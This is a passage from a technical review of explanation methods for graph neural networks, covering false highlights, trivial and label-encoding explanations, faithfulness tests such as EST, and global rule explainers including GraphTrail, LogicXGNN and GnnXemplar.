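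The large-ring score has the same problem as in B-XAIC. If this GIN was as poor at detecting large rings as the one Proszewska and colleagues trained, an explainer that highlights those rings well is matching the rule behind the labels better than the GNN does. The main experiments also didn't test explainers on molecules without the motif, where PGExplainer did worst. NICE is therefore evidence that newer explainers find motifs more completely, but not that they avoid false highlights.

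### What false highlights do to a global rule

None of these three teams built a global rule from their explanations, so the effect of false highlights on such a rule must be inferred from how a global explainer uses them. GLGExplainer has to assign every false highlight to a concept. Highlighted pieces that look nothing like the motif may form their own concept and leave the rule for the motif intact, but pieces that resemble the motif do more damage.

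Suppose a GNN detects large rings perfectly in 10,000 molecules, of which 568 have one, the same share as in B-XAIC. The explainer returns the large ring for 90% of these, or 511 molecules. For only 6% of the other 9,432 molecules, or 566, it returns an ordinary six-atom ring, which GLGExplainer puts in the same concept as the large rings. The concept then appears in more molecules without a large ring than with one, so the rule with the highest fidelity ignores it and always predicts "no large ring". This rule agrees with the GNN on 94.3% of the molecules but doesn't show what the GNN detects.

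The same errors do less harm when the classes are equally common. If the motif's concept appears in 90% of class 1 graphs and 6% of class 0 graphs, the rule based on it has a fidelity of 0.92. False highlights are therefore most harmful for rare classes, such as toxic compounds in a large screening library, and users often most want to understand these classes.

False highlights can also make a global explanation include a reason the model does not use. In the DT+GNN example, if an explainer returned some fragment from each cycle graph, the global rule could contain a clause such as "cycle if this fragment is present", although the model's actual rule is "cycle unless there is a house".

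Passing the outlier test would not be enough to prevent this, because a top-k cut returns k bonds even if all the weights are equal. A global explainer therefore needs a cut that can return no bonds. Equal weights have no drop for the 40% drop rule of Azzolin and colleagues to use, so someone would have to decide whether the rule returns every bond or none in that case.

The outlier test could serve as such a cut by keeping only bonds with unusually high weights, but it would work only for small motifs. An indole makes up an average of 31% of the bonds in molecules that contain one. If a perfect explainer gave those bonds a weight of 1 and all others 0, none would count as an outlier, and the cut would discard the whole indole.

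## Subgraphs that reveal the class without showing what the model uses

Azzolin and colleagues suggested using rule fidelity as a proxy for the quality of local explanations, because missed motifs and false highlights can both lower it. The proxy can fail because an explainer can return subgraphs unrelated to how the GNN makes its predictions, and the rule built from them can still match those predictions perfectly.

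### A perfect score from arbitrary bonds

Suppose a GNN classifies molecules as mutagenic if they contain a nitro group, and every molecule in the dataset contains both carbon–carbon and carbon–hydrogen bonds. An explainer runs the GNN and returns one carbon–carbon bond if the prediction is "mutagenic" and one carbon–hydrogen bond otherwise.

GLGExplainer then receives a single bond from each molecule. It can give each type of bond its own concept and learn the rules "mutagenic if carbon–carbon" and "not mutagenic if carbon–hydrogen". These rules match the GNN on every molecule, so rule fidelity, concept purity and class-discriminability are all 1. But the GNN uses neither type of bond. If the local explainer swapped the two types, the rules would be reversed and the scores would stay the same.

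Every molecule contains both types of bond, so only the explainer's choice between them encodes the label. Data-grounded fidelity exposes this with a score of 0, because it checks for the bonds in the molecules themselves. It would not expose an encoding based on a feature that happens to correlate with the class. If chlorine were present in exactly the molecules with a nitro group, an explainer could return the chlorine atoms, and the rule "mutagenic if chlorine" would have a data-grounded fidelity of 1.

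Returning whole molecules can also give a high score. GLGExplainer's embedding network is itself a GNN, so it could learn to sort whole molecules into "mutagenic" and "not mutagenic" concepts. The rule would then match the original GNN about as well as a second GNN can imitate it, but it would not show whether the original GNN uses nitro groups.

Good explanations can also score badly. In the Stars dataset of Longa and colleagues, the class depends on the number of stars. If a perfect explainer returned every star as a separate piece, all graphs would have the same concept vector, because GLGExplainer records which concepts occur but not how often. With three equally common classes, rule fidelity would then be one third.

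The proposal therefore works at most when fidelity is low. Low fidelity can reveal subgraphs that carry no information about the class, once other causes such as bad clustering are ruled out. High fidelity shows that the subgraphs separate the classes, but not that the GNN uses them. Testing whether it does requires changing the graphs and rerunning the GNN, which is not part of measuring rule fidelity.

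### Trivial explanations

The explainer in this example ignores the GNN's reasons by design. A more realistic one looks for the smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction, and this can also leave out the reasons. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, gave such subgraphs a formal definition. For a classifier g and a graph G, a subgraph R is a trivial explanation if

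- R is part of G, or all of it
- g(R) = g(G)
- no smaller subgraph R′ of G has g(R′) = g(G)

The version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, calls these "minimal explanations". The team proved that several self-interpretable GNNs reach their lowest possible training loss exactly when they return trivial explanations. The proof assumes perfect accuracy and edge scores that are all 0 or 1. Under these assumptions, the classification part of the loss is already as low as it can be, and the rest grows with the size of the subgraph.

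Two different GNNs can have the same trivial explanations. Suppose one predicts class 1 if a graph has at least one edge, and the other only if every node has an edge. For both, a single edge is enough to get class 1 and a single node is enough to get class 0. A global explainer would receive edges from class 1 and single nodes from class 0, and produce the same rule for both GNNs, with a fidelity of 1 for each. Yet their predictions differ on any graph that has an edge and an isolated node. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues point out that global explanations built from local ones, including GLGExplainer's, can inherit this problem.

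The same thing would happen on BAMultiShapes with a GNN that had learned the labelling rule perfectly. In class 1, the trivial explanation is the pair of shapes. In class 0, it is always a single node, even if the graph contains a house, a grid and a wheel, because a single node contains no shapes and so belongs to class 0. The global rule would have a fidelity of 1 but would not show that a third shape cancels the effect of the other two. A reader who applied the rule to a graph with all three shapes would find a house and a grid and put the graph in the wrong class.

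### Zero faithfulness

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues compare trivial explanations with a measure of faithfulness that combines sufficiency and necessity. Let Δ be 1 if a change to the graph changes the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. Then

Suf(R) = exp(−average Δ over random changes to the rest of the graph)

Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−average Δ over random changes to R)

Faith(R) = 2 × Suf(R) × Nec(R) / (Suf(R) + Nec(R))

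The last line is the harmonic mean, which is 0 whenever either part is 0. The paper states that necessity reaches 1 when every change to R alters the prediction, but the formula gives 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The highest possible faithfulness is therefore about 0.77.

They prove that trivial explanations have zero faithfulness on some tasks. Their example is the GNN that checks whether a graph has at least one edge. In a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation. It is fully sufficient, since the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the other two edges. But removing it also leaves the prediction unchanged, because two edges remain. Its necessity is therefore 0, and so is its faithfulness. Only an explanation with all three edges has a necessity above 0.

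A single-edge explanation can score zero here without being misleading, because this GNN checks only for an edge, and the global rule "class 1 if the graph has an edge" would be correct. The theorem shows that this measure requires an explanation to include every cause of a prediction, while a trivial explanation gives only one. The pair of GNNs with identical explanations is the more serious problem for global rules.

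### When the two notions coincide

A prime implicant explanation is a stricter kind of explanation. It is a subgraph R such that the prediction stays the same for every subgraph of the input graph that contains R, and no smaller part of R has this property. For a GNN that requires every node to have an edge, a prime implicant explanation of a triangle needs two edges. If it had only one, adding the third node without an edge would change the prediction.

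Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues proved three results about these explanations:

- If a GNN predicts class 1 whenever certain nodes and edges exist, every trivial explanation of a class 1 graph is also a prime implicant explanation.
- An explanation has maximal sufficiency exactly when it contains a prime implicant explanation.
- Its necessity is above 0 exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation of the graph.

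The condition in the first result covers tasks in which the GNN detects motifs. In the house-and-grid task, suppose a class 1 graph contains one house and one grid, and the GNN predicts class 1 only when both are complete. The trivial explanation then consists of the house and the grid, and removing any part of it changes the prediction. It is also the only prime implicant explanation. Its faithfulness is 0.77, the maximum.

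If either motif is enough for class 1, a trivial explanation can be unfaithful. A house has 6 edges and a 3 × 3 grid has 12, so the trivial explanation of a graph with both is always the house. Its faithfulness is 0 because it does not overlap with the grid. If every class 1 graph contained both motifs, a global explainer would never receive a grid and would systematically miss that motif, even though each local explanation is correct.

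### Explanations that encode the label

Self-interpretable GNNs can learn a code like the one in the bond example through ordinary training. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset called RBGV. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to its class.

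The extractor, the module that selects the subgraph, can count the red and blue nodes itself and then select the violet node for class 1 or the green node for class 0. The classifier sees only this node, so it only has to learn that violet means class 1. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation doesn't show that the GNN compares the numbers of red and blue nodes.

The team proved that this solution reaches the lowest possible expected loss in five published designs of self-interpretable GNN, because it makes no classification errors and its one-node explanations are the smallest non-empty ones. The proof requires every graph to contain the same set of nodes, one for each class. A second theorem extends the result to larger subgraphs. If the subgraphs used as a code are no larger than the true explanation, the loss is no higher than that of a solution that outputs the true explanation.

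To show that real GNNs can learn such codes, the team trained three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) with an extra loss that rewarded them for returning explanations chosen in advance. On Mutagenicity, the chosen explanation was all the hydrogen atoms for mutagenic molecules and all the carbon atoms for the others. The GNNs learned to return these atoms with F1 scores of 93% to 95%, and their accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of that of normally trained versions. A user of such a GNN would see hydrogen atoms given as the reason a molecule was classified as mutagenic.

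The same method can produce explanations that look right. The team added coloured patches that also revealed the class to a dataset of handwritten digits, then trained two GNNs to return only the digit as the explanation. The explanations matched the digit almost perfectly, and accuracy was about 100%. When the team swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.1% for one GNN and 3.4% for the other. Both GNNs were relying on the colours even though their explanations showed the digit, so high plausibility does not rule out a hidden reason either.

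### Which faithfulness scores miss them

The manipulated GNNs' explanations are known to be unfaithful, so the team used them to test faithfulness scores. The team counted how often each score rejected an explanation, allowing up to 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency score rejects an explanation if any of its changes to the rest of the graph alters the prediction or makes it very uncertain.

Several scores rejected almost none of the false explanations in some settings:

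- On RBGV, this happened to a score that randomly removes edges outside the explanation. The class depends on the number of nodes of each colour, so removing edges has no effect.
- On a dataset of short texts, where the chosen explanations were a comma and a full stop, it happened to Fidelity−, which keeps only the explanation.
- On Mutagenicity, it happened to Fidelity+, which removes the explanation.

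Combining sufficiency and necessity does not solve the problem. If the GNN receives only the green node, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes. The rule treats a tie as class 0, so the prediction stays the same and the green node appears sufficient. If the green node is removed, the classifier has no input and its prediction becomes uncertain, so the node also appears necessary. In a sense it is, because the classifier relies on the code. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

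### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation and varies everything else:

EST(R, G) = the largest change in the prediction over all subgraphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

In practice, EST samples these subgraphs by keeping each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then doing the same for the remaining edges. It resembles the sufficiency test in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, but it uses the worst case instead of an average, so it rejects an explanation if even one sampled subgraph changes the prediction. In the bond example, EST would reject the carbon–carbon bond as soon as a sample left out the nitro group.

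Wherever another score rejected almost none of the false explanations, EST rejected about half or more. For one GNN on RBGV, increasing the budget to as many as 1,000 samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other scores levelled off at about 17% or did not change. EST probably misses so many false explanations because it samples at random. If a graph has 80 blue nodes and 20 red ones, a random half of each colour will almost never contain more red nodes than blue, although some subgraphs do.

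A test that rejected everything would also do well on this benchmark. The team therefore trained GNNs to return all the relevant nodes, and EST rejected only 1% to 7% of those explanations. A score that replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another rejected 35% to 93% of them, so its rejections are weak evidence that an explanation is bad.

Finally, the team trained the GNNs normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. The rejection rates are averages over random seeds.

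| Dataset | GNN | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fidelity− (%) | Rejected by random edge removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |

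On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted background patches, while GSAT highlighted the digit. In one run on RBGV, SMGNN used the green and violet nodes to mark class 0, without any manipulation. Fidelity− accepted all of these explanations, while EST rejected 99% of them. In one run on the same dataset, GSAT mostly returned a single red node for class 0 and a single blue node for class 1. These trivial explanations hide that the GNN has to count.

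The Mutagenicity results are less clear, because nobody knows everything those GNNs use. EST can also reject a good explanation when a sampled subgraph is unlike the training data. An explanation can pass the test without being useful. On the text dataset, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT returned the whole graph every time.

### Explanations that change when repeated

Another check is to feed a self-interpretable GNN its own explanation and see whether it selects the same edges again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu et al., 2026) studies why the second explanation often differs. Edge scores depend on node vectors, which depend on messages from neighbours. Weakening some edges in the first explanation changes those messages and therefore the scores.

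On BA-2Motifs, the scores of edges in the planted motif hardly changed, while those of some background edges changed a lot. The team hypothesizes that the GNN has learned a fixed signal for some edges, and that the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. A strong penalty on explanation size weakened this pattern. At the highest setting, the scores of motif edges also became unstable, and accuracy fell from about 95% to 81%.

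Their correction, self-denoising, lowers the score of unstable edges. If an edge scores m at first and its score changes by Δs on the second pass, the new score is

max(0, (1 − η Δs) m)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, a background edge whose score falls from 0.85 to 0.35 ends up at 0.43, while a motif edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.75 keeps 0.76. The correction could remove some of the background pieces that would otherwise reach a global explainer.

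It would not reliably remove a code. On RBGV, if the extractor receives only the green node, it counts a tie and selects that node again, so this explanation is perfectly consistent. Adjusting the size penalty does not guarantee good explanations either. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that a weak penalty leads to redundant explanations that differ between random seeds. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues showed that explanations can also be unfaithful when the penalty is strong.

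### What carries over to post-hoc explainers

The experiments on degenerate and self-inconsistent explanations used only self-interpretable GNNs. The proofs about degenerate explanations depend on training the extractor and classifier together, so that the classifier can learn which class the extractor encodes with each subgraph. A post-hoc explainer such as PGExplainer is applied after the GNN has been trained, so the GNN cannot learn that a carbon–carbon bond means "mutagenic". The explainer could still find a meaningless fragment that the GNN happens to put in the right class, since GNNs can behave oddly on fragments. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

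GLGExplainer reintroduces part of the problem, because its embedding and logic networks learn from whatever subgraphs PGExplainer returns. PGExplainer is trained separately, so it isn't rewarded for encoding the class in its choice of subgraph. But if its mistakes differ between classes, the logic network can learn to predict the class from them. It did this on the three-class version of BAMultiShapes, where it treated the grid borders as a sign of class 1.

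The results on trivial explanations carry over more directly, because the definition and the examples apply to any graph classifier, whichever method finds the subgraph. Only the proof that training leads to trivial explanations is specific to self-interpretable GNNs. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues expect their findings to apply to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because these also look for small subgraphs that keep the prediction. However, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use soft masks and imperfect optimisation, so they may not find the smallest such subgraph.

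*MPGE* (2026), which introduces a post-hoc explainer for molecules, also advises against treating good fidelity as proof of a good explanation, although it notes that the work on degenerate explanations concerns self-interpretable GNNs.

### The case for small subgraphs

Despite these problems, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues defend trivial explanations for tasks based on motifs, where they are the smallest explanations that are provably sufficient. The alternatives can be too large to read. For the GNN that checks for at least one edge, the most faithful explanation is the whole graph. For the GNN that requires every node to have an edge, a prime implicant explanation must cover every node, so it grows with the graph. Finding and checking such explanations is also intractable in general, because it involves running the GNN on all possible subgraphs.

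A small subgraph is enough for some purposes. A chemist looking for a fragment to investigate needs only one that the GNN classifies as mutagenic, even if the molecule contains others. A fragment that is just a plain carbon chain may point to a fault in the GNN. One reason per graph can also be enough to build a global rule, provided that the explainer returns each reason for at least some of the graphs.

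This defence does not extend to arbitrary codes. The GNN must at least assign a trivial explanation the same class as the full graph, but it need not do so for the carbon–carbon bond in the first example. The rule built from such bonds also cannot predict how the GNN will classify a new molecule, because the explainer needs the GNN's prediction before it can choose a bond.

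## Global rules that do not rely on the usual local explainers

If PGExplainer misses a motif or highlights background, GLGExplainer cannot correct the mistake. Newer global explainers try to avoid this problem. GraphTrail, LogicXGNN and GnnXemplar leave out the local explainer and start from the vectors that the GNN computes for each node. A method from August 2026 keeps local explanations but proves that each one is sufficient for its prediction.

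### GraphTrail: computation trees as concepts

Armgaan and colleagues built GraphTrail on the fact that, after L layers of message passing, an atom's vector depends only on its computation tree. This tree has the atom at its root, its neighbours on the first level, their neighbours on the second, and so on for L levels. An atom can occur several times because messages travel both ways along each bond. In nitrobenzene, for example, the nitrogen's two-level tree has a carbon and two oxygens on the first level. On the second, the carbon leads to the nitrogen and two ring carbons, and each oxygen leads back to the nitrogen.

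Atoms with identical trees have identical vectors. If hydrogens are left out, the nine atoms of nitrobenzene have only five different two-layer trees. GraphTrail uses the trees as its candidate concepts, so a molecule with 30 atoms contributes at most 30 candidates, although it has about a billion subsets of atoms. GraphTrail matches trees exactly, so it cannot group different trees into one concept.

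To choose among the candidates, GraphTrail computes Shapley values, which SubgraphX uses for single graphs. Here the players are all the different trees in the dataset. The value of a set S of trees is

V(S) = Σ over graphs G of log Φ(G_S)_y

where Φ(G_S)_y is the probability that the GNN gives to the true class y when only nodes with a tree in S count towards the graph's vector. Suppose a graph contains tree A three times and tree B twice, and the GNN adds up its node vectors. The full graph vector is 3h_A + 2h_B, and without B it is 3h_A. GraphTrail therefore doesn't need to run message passing on a damaged graph, although the shortened sum may still be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Like SubgraphX, GraphTrail samples the sets instead of trying them all.

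The k trees with the highest values go to symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. An evolutionary algorithm combines the trees with AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR, keeps the best formulas and varies them at random. For each class it minimises

(number of graphs on which the formula and the GNN disagree) + α × (number of operators and variables in the formula)

On most datasets, fidelity stopped rising at about k = 50. The table shows rule fidelity on test graphs, averaged over three seeds, with and without selection by Shapley value.

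| Dataset | GraphTrail | Same method with random trees |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.01 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.02 |

GraphTrail outperformed GLGExplainer on all four datasets in this comparison. On BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity, it leads only when GLGExplainer's scores come from the rerun, because GLGExplainer's originally published scores are higher than GraphTrail's. With a graph attention network on BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail's fidelity of 1.00 and GLGExplainer's 0.93 are equally uninformative, because that network could not distinguish the shapes.

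GraphTrail doesn't use a local explainer, so it cannot miss a motif because of a badly trained mask or a poorly chosen threshold. It also handles redundant evidence better. If either a house or a grid is enough for class 1, Shapley values divide the credit between them, whereas a search for the smallest sufficient subgraph returns only the house. GraphTrail's formula may still omit one of the two motifs if they always occur together, because the shorter formula then fits equally well.

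The selection step may also leave out trees that cause the GNN's mistakes, because such trees lower V(S), which rewards trees that help the GNN predict the true class. The formula is built only from the k selected trees. Using trees creates another difficulty, because each tree includes everything within L bonds of its root. In a three-layer GNN, nitro groups with different surroundings have different trees, so one chemical motif may need several concepts. Like GLGExplainer's rules, GraphTrail's formulas record whether a concept is present but not how often it occurs.

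### GraphTrail's displayed subgraphs

People cannot easily read computation trees, so GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with the neighbourhood that most often produces it. This choice is partly arbitrary. For example, every atom in a ring of five or six carbons has two carbon neighbours, so all the trees are the same and either ring could represent them. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping such subgraphs does not change the formula's fidelity.

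The code also introduces an error, which *LogicXGNN* traces to a function that combines two versions of each tree, one with the atoms' elements and one with their identification numbers. The function pairs atoms by their position in the two lists, but the lists may be in different orders. In a methyl group (a carbon bonded to three hydrogens), for example, it might label the central atom as hydrogen and one of the outer atoms as carbon, producing a hydrogen with several bonds, which is chemically impossible. A comment in the public code marks the assumption that the orders match as incorrect.

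*LogicXGNN* reports that Armgaan and colleagues acknowledged the bug and the invalid subgraphs in GraphTrail, and that they had redrawn the subgraphs in their paper by hand. This weakens one of GraphTrail's most impressive results. On Mutagenicity, they reported that the formula included six of eight known toxicophores (chemical groups associated with toxicity), two of them only as possible extensions of the structures shown. If someone corrected the drawings by hand, knowledge of chemistry may have influenced which groups appeared in them.

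GraphTrail also argued that the bug does not affect fidelity, which it computes on the trees. That is correct for the tree formula, but a user sees the subgraphs. LogicXGNN measured the fidelity of both the formulas and the subgraphs for a GCN on each dataset, using data-grounded fidelity for the subgraphs.

| Dataset | Fidelity of the tree formula (%) | Data-grounded fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
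| BAMultiShapes | 84.7 ± 4.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 73.9 ± 1.5 | 65.9 ± 3.8 |
| NCI1 | 68.7 ± 0.9 | 60.0 ± 4.9 |
| IMDB | 66.7 ± 10.9 | 35.4 ± 2.9 |
| BBBP | 97.2 ± 0.9 | 50.0 ± 0.0 |

On BBBP, none of the displayed subgraphs was chemically valid. GraphTrail's rules describe only one class and assign all other graphs to the second. Since no molecule contains a chemically invalid subgraph, the rules put every molecule in the second class, which gives exactly 50% when both classes have equal weight. The paper does not state whether the 97% also uses class weights, so part of the drop may come from a change of measure.

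Wrong labels cannot explain every loss in the table. All nodes in BAMultiShapes have the same features, so mixing them up does no harm, and the drop there is small. IMDB's graphs have no node features either, yet fidelity fell by 31 points. The more likely cause on IMDB is the choice of one neighbourhood for each tree, because a large neighbourhood in a dense graph rarely recurs exactly.

*LogicXGNN* gives inconsistent figures for Mutagenicity. Its introduction states that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs was valid, but its results section reports that 61.9% were. GraphTrail thus removes the local explainer's errors but not grounding errors, which its code made worse. Correcting the labels would probably help a good deal on molecules, but neither team reports testing this.

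### LogicXGNN: structure, activations and grounding rules

LogicXGNN also examines every node, but it records the structure around the node from the start. For a GNN with L layers, it computes a Weisfeiler–Lehman hash of the neighbourhood within L steps of the node. This hash is a short code that is the same for neighbourhoods with the same shape, and it does not encode the atoms' elements. In a one-layer GNN, for example, the nitrogen of a nitro group and the ring carbon next to it have the same hash, because each has three neighbours that are not bonded to one another.

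LogicXGNN tells such nodes apart using the GNN's vectors. It trains a decision tree to predict the class the GNN assigns to a graph from the vector of the whole graph. For each entry the tree uses, it then applies the tree's threshold to the same entry of each node's vector, recording 1 if the entry is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The hash and these bits together form a predicate, LogicXGNN's version of a concept. A graph satisfies a predicate if at least one of its nodes does.

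A second decision tree learns the rule. Its input is a table with one row per graph and one column per predicate, and each path through the tree becomes a clause. In a small example from *LogicXGNN*, five graphs yield six predicates, and the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours. Since every graph follows exactly one path, the rules never conflict and always assign a class. This removes the ambiguity that greatly weakened GLGExplainer's results in the data-grounded test.

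The remaining step is to translate each predicate into the original features. LogicXGNN groups the nodes of a neighbourhood into orbits, which are sets of nodes that one could swap without changing the shape. In the neighbourhood around a nitro group's nitrogen, the nitrogen is one orbit and its three neighbours are another. A further decision tree learns which features distinguish neighbourhoods with the same hash but different bits. Its grounding rule might be "the centre is nitrogen, and at least two of the three neighbours are oxygen". One such rule can cover many subgraphs, so no single example has to represent them all.

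### How well LogicXGNN's rules match the GNN

When explaining GCNs, LogicXGNN had a data-grounded fidelity of 82.7% on BAMultiShapes, 81.4% on Mutagenicity, 73.8% on NCI1, 85.3% on BBBP and 74.2% on IMDB. It took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, while GraphTrail took more than five hours. GraphTrail could not finish within the time limit on the three larger datasets either. On those datasets, LogicXGNN scored 87.4% for Reddit discussions, 65.0% for GitHub networks and 59.7% for Twitch networks.

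The Twitch result is weak, less than ten points above what a constant rule would score. The three runs listed in the appendix scored lower, at 57.5%, 57.8% and 55.0%, and their average of 56.8% does not match the 59.7% in the main results.

The comparison with other methods favours LogicXGNN. For GraphTrail and GLGExplainer, the team searched each graph for an exact copy of the displayed subgraph, but for LogicXGNN, a neighbourhood also counted if it had the right shape and satisfied the grounding rule. This is a reasonable way to apply LogicXGNN's explanations, but the scores do not measure how well a user would do with only the pictures. The team also reports the best result over several tree depths without saying whether it chose the depth on separate data.

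A more serious problem is that LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the GNN classifies correctly, so it has no examples of the GNN's errors to learn from. The team presents the recovery of the true labelling rule on BAMultiShapes as a success, but its GCN was only 80.5% accurate there. A complete description of that GCN should differ from the true rule on about one graph in five.

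The true rule would agree with this GCN on 80.5% of graphs, close to LogicXGNN's score of 82.7%, although the class weights make the two figures only roughly comparable. The evidence is better on NCI1, where the rules matched the GNN's predictions 73.8% of the time but the true labels only 63.6% of the time, so they must capture some of the GNN's own behaviour.

LogicXGNN removes the local explainer's omissions and much of the grounding error. It does not test whether the GNN depends on the patterns in its rules, so a rule could rest on a feature that merely occurs alongside the one the GNN uses. The rules also don't account for how often a pattern occurs, even though this affects the GCN's averaged graph vector.

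The drawback is longer rules with less familiar symbols. A house attached to different parts of a random network has many different neighbourhoods, each with its own hash, so LogicXGNN's predicates for BAMultiShapes are numbered as high as 4,495. With a tree depth of five, the rule for class 0 has ten clauses, and recovering all three pairs of shapes required a depth of ten. The displayed subgraphs are more stable than those of the other methods but still vary. Across three seeds, 67% recurred on Mutagenicity and 60% on BBBP, compared with 37.5% and 20% for GraphTrail.

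*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* extends this idea with TreeX, which reconstructs the GNN's raw class scores, not just its predicted class. TreeX gives each rule a vector, adds up the weighted vectors of the rules that apply to a graph, and passes the sum to the GNN's original classifier. Its predictions matched the GNN's on 89.0% of graphs in BAMultiShapes, 80.4% in Mutagenicity and 74.2% in NCI1. The paper treats these figures as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity, but its formula has no class weights, and TreeX identifies concepts by comparing vectors instead of searching for exact subgraphs. Deleting a graph's most important rule lowered the score of the predicted class, which shows that the rule matters in the reconstruction but not necessarily in the GNN.

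### GnnXemplar: typical nodes described in words

The previous methods look for patterns that recur exactly, but such patterns are rare in large networks whose nodes have hundreds of features. Armgaan and colleagues developed GnnXemplar for these networks. It describes groups of similar nodes.

GnnXemplar first chooses typical nodes, called exemplars. A node represents all nodes of the same predicted class that have it among their k nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between GNN vectors. The method repeatedly adds the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered. This greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The guarantee applies directly to how well the exemplars represent other nodes, but only as measured by the GNN's vectors, and it does not ensure that the later descriptions are correct.

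A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function that returns true or false. The language model's input includes the features of nodes inside and outside the exemplar's group, the classes that the GNN predicts for their neighbours, and how much the features of nearby nodes differ from the exemplar's. GnnXemplar runs the function, shows the language model the nodes that the function got wrong, and prompts it for a better version, until the function is accurate enough or the attempts run out. Finally, the language model translates the code into plain language. A class's complete explanation joins its exemplars' rules with OR.

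The table compares GnnXemplar's fidelity with the best of three explainers that the team adapted from graph classification, including GLGExplainer.

| Dataset | Classes | GnnXemplar | Best adapted explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora (citations) | 7 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 40 | 0.84 | no result |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 10 | 0.78 | no result |
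| Amazon-ratings (products) | 5 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Questions (website users) | 2 | 0.92 | no result |
| Minesweeper (grid cells) | 2 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes (planted houses) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The adapted explainers score about 0.50 even with six or seven classes. The team probably scored each class's rule as a separate yes-or-no question, in which case guessing would also score about 0.50. Both main steps contributed to GnnXemplar's results, since fidelity fell when the team chose exemplars at random or gave the language model only one attempt.

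GnnXemplar avoids the local explainer and exact subgraph matching, but its rules can refer to the GNN's other predictions. One rule for TAGCora is that papers on neural networks tend to have neighbours on the same topic. If the rule uses the neighbours' predicted topics, applying it to a new paper requires running the GNN on its neighbours first. The rule then describes a regularity among predictions without showing what in the input produced them. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that GnnXemplar has access only to the GNN's vectors and cannot show in detail how features and connections interact inside the network.

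Such a rule can still reveal a mistake by the GNN. In the Questions dataset, inactive users connect mainly to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described users with inactive neighbours. Comparing true and predicted labels around some of these users showed that the GNN had wrongly classified their neighbours as inactive too. Only 68% of the users that the GNN classified as inactive were actually inactive. The rule reproduced the GNN's error rather than the true pattern, which is what a good explanation of the GNN should do.

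In a survey of 60 people, participants preferred the written explanation to a drawing of the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons. This suggests that text is easier to use, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful. The language model may also introduce errors when it turns the tested Python function into prose, and the fidelity check covers only the function.

### Keeping local explanations and averaging them

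Other researchers keep the local explanations and try to make them more reliable. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) selects ten nodes per class that differ as much as possible, applies Integrated Gradients to each, and ranks the input features for each class by their average absolute score. Averaging reduces the influence of one bad explanation but does not remove an error that all ten share.

The GRAFT paper tests its method by adding an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of the other nodes, then retraining the GNN. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, and first in nine of them. The test is easier than it looks, because counting which features are common in the class would probably also put the artificial one near the top. GRAFT also does not turn its scores into a logical rule, so it cannot show that two features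 matter only in combination.

### Rules from provably sufficient explanations

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, offer a stronger guarantee for each local explanation. Their method, AXSGC, explains simple graph convolution networks (SGCs), which combine the features of nearby nodes without the nonlinear functions of other GNNs. The score of class c for node v is a plain sum:

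score(v, c) = Σ over nodes u and features j of W_vu X_uj Θ_jc

X_uj is 1 if node u has feature j and 0 otherwise. W_vu measures how strongly u influences v through the graph, and Θ_jc is the learned weight of feature j for class c.

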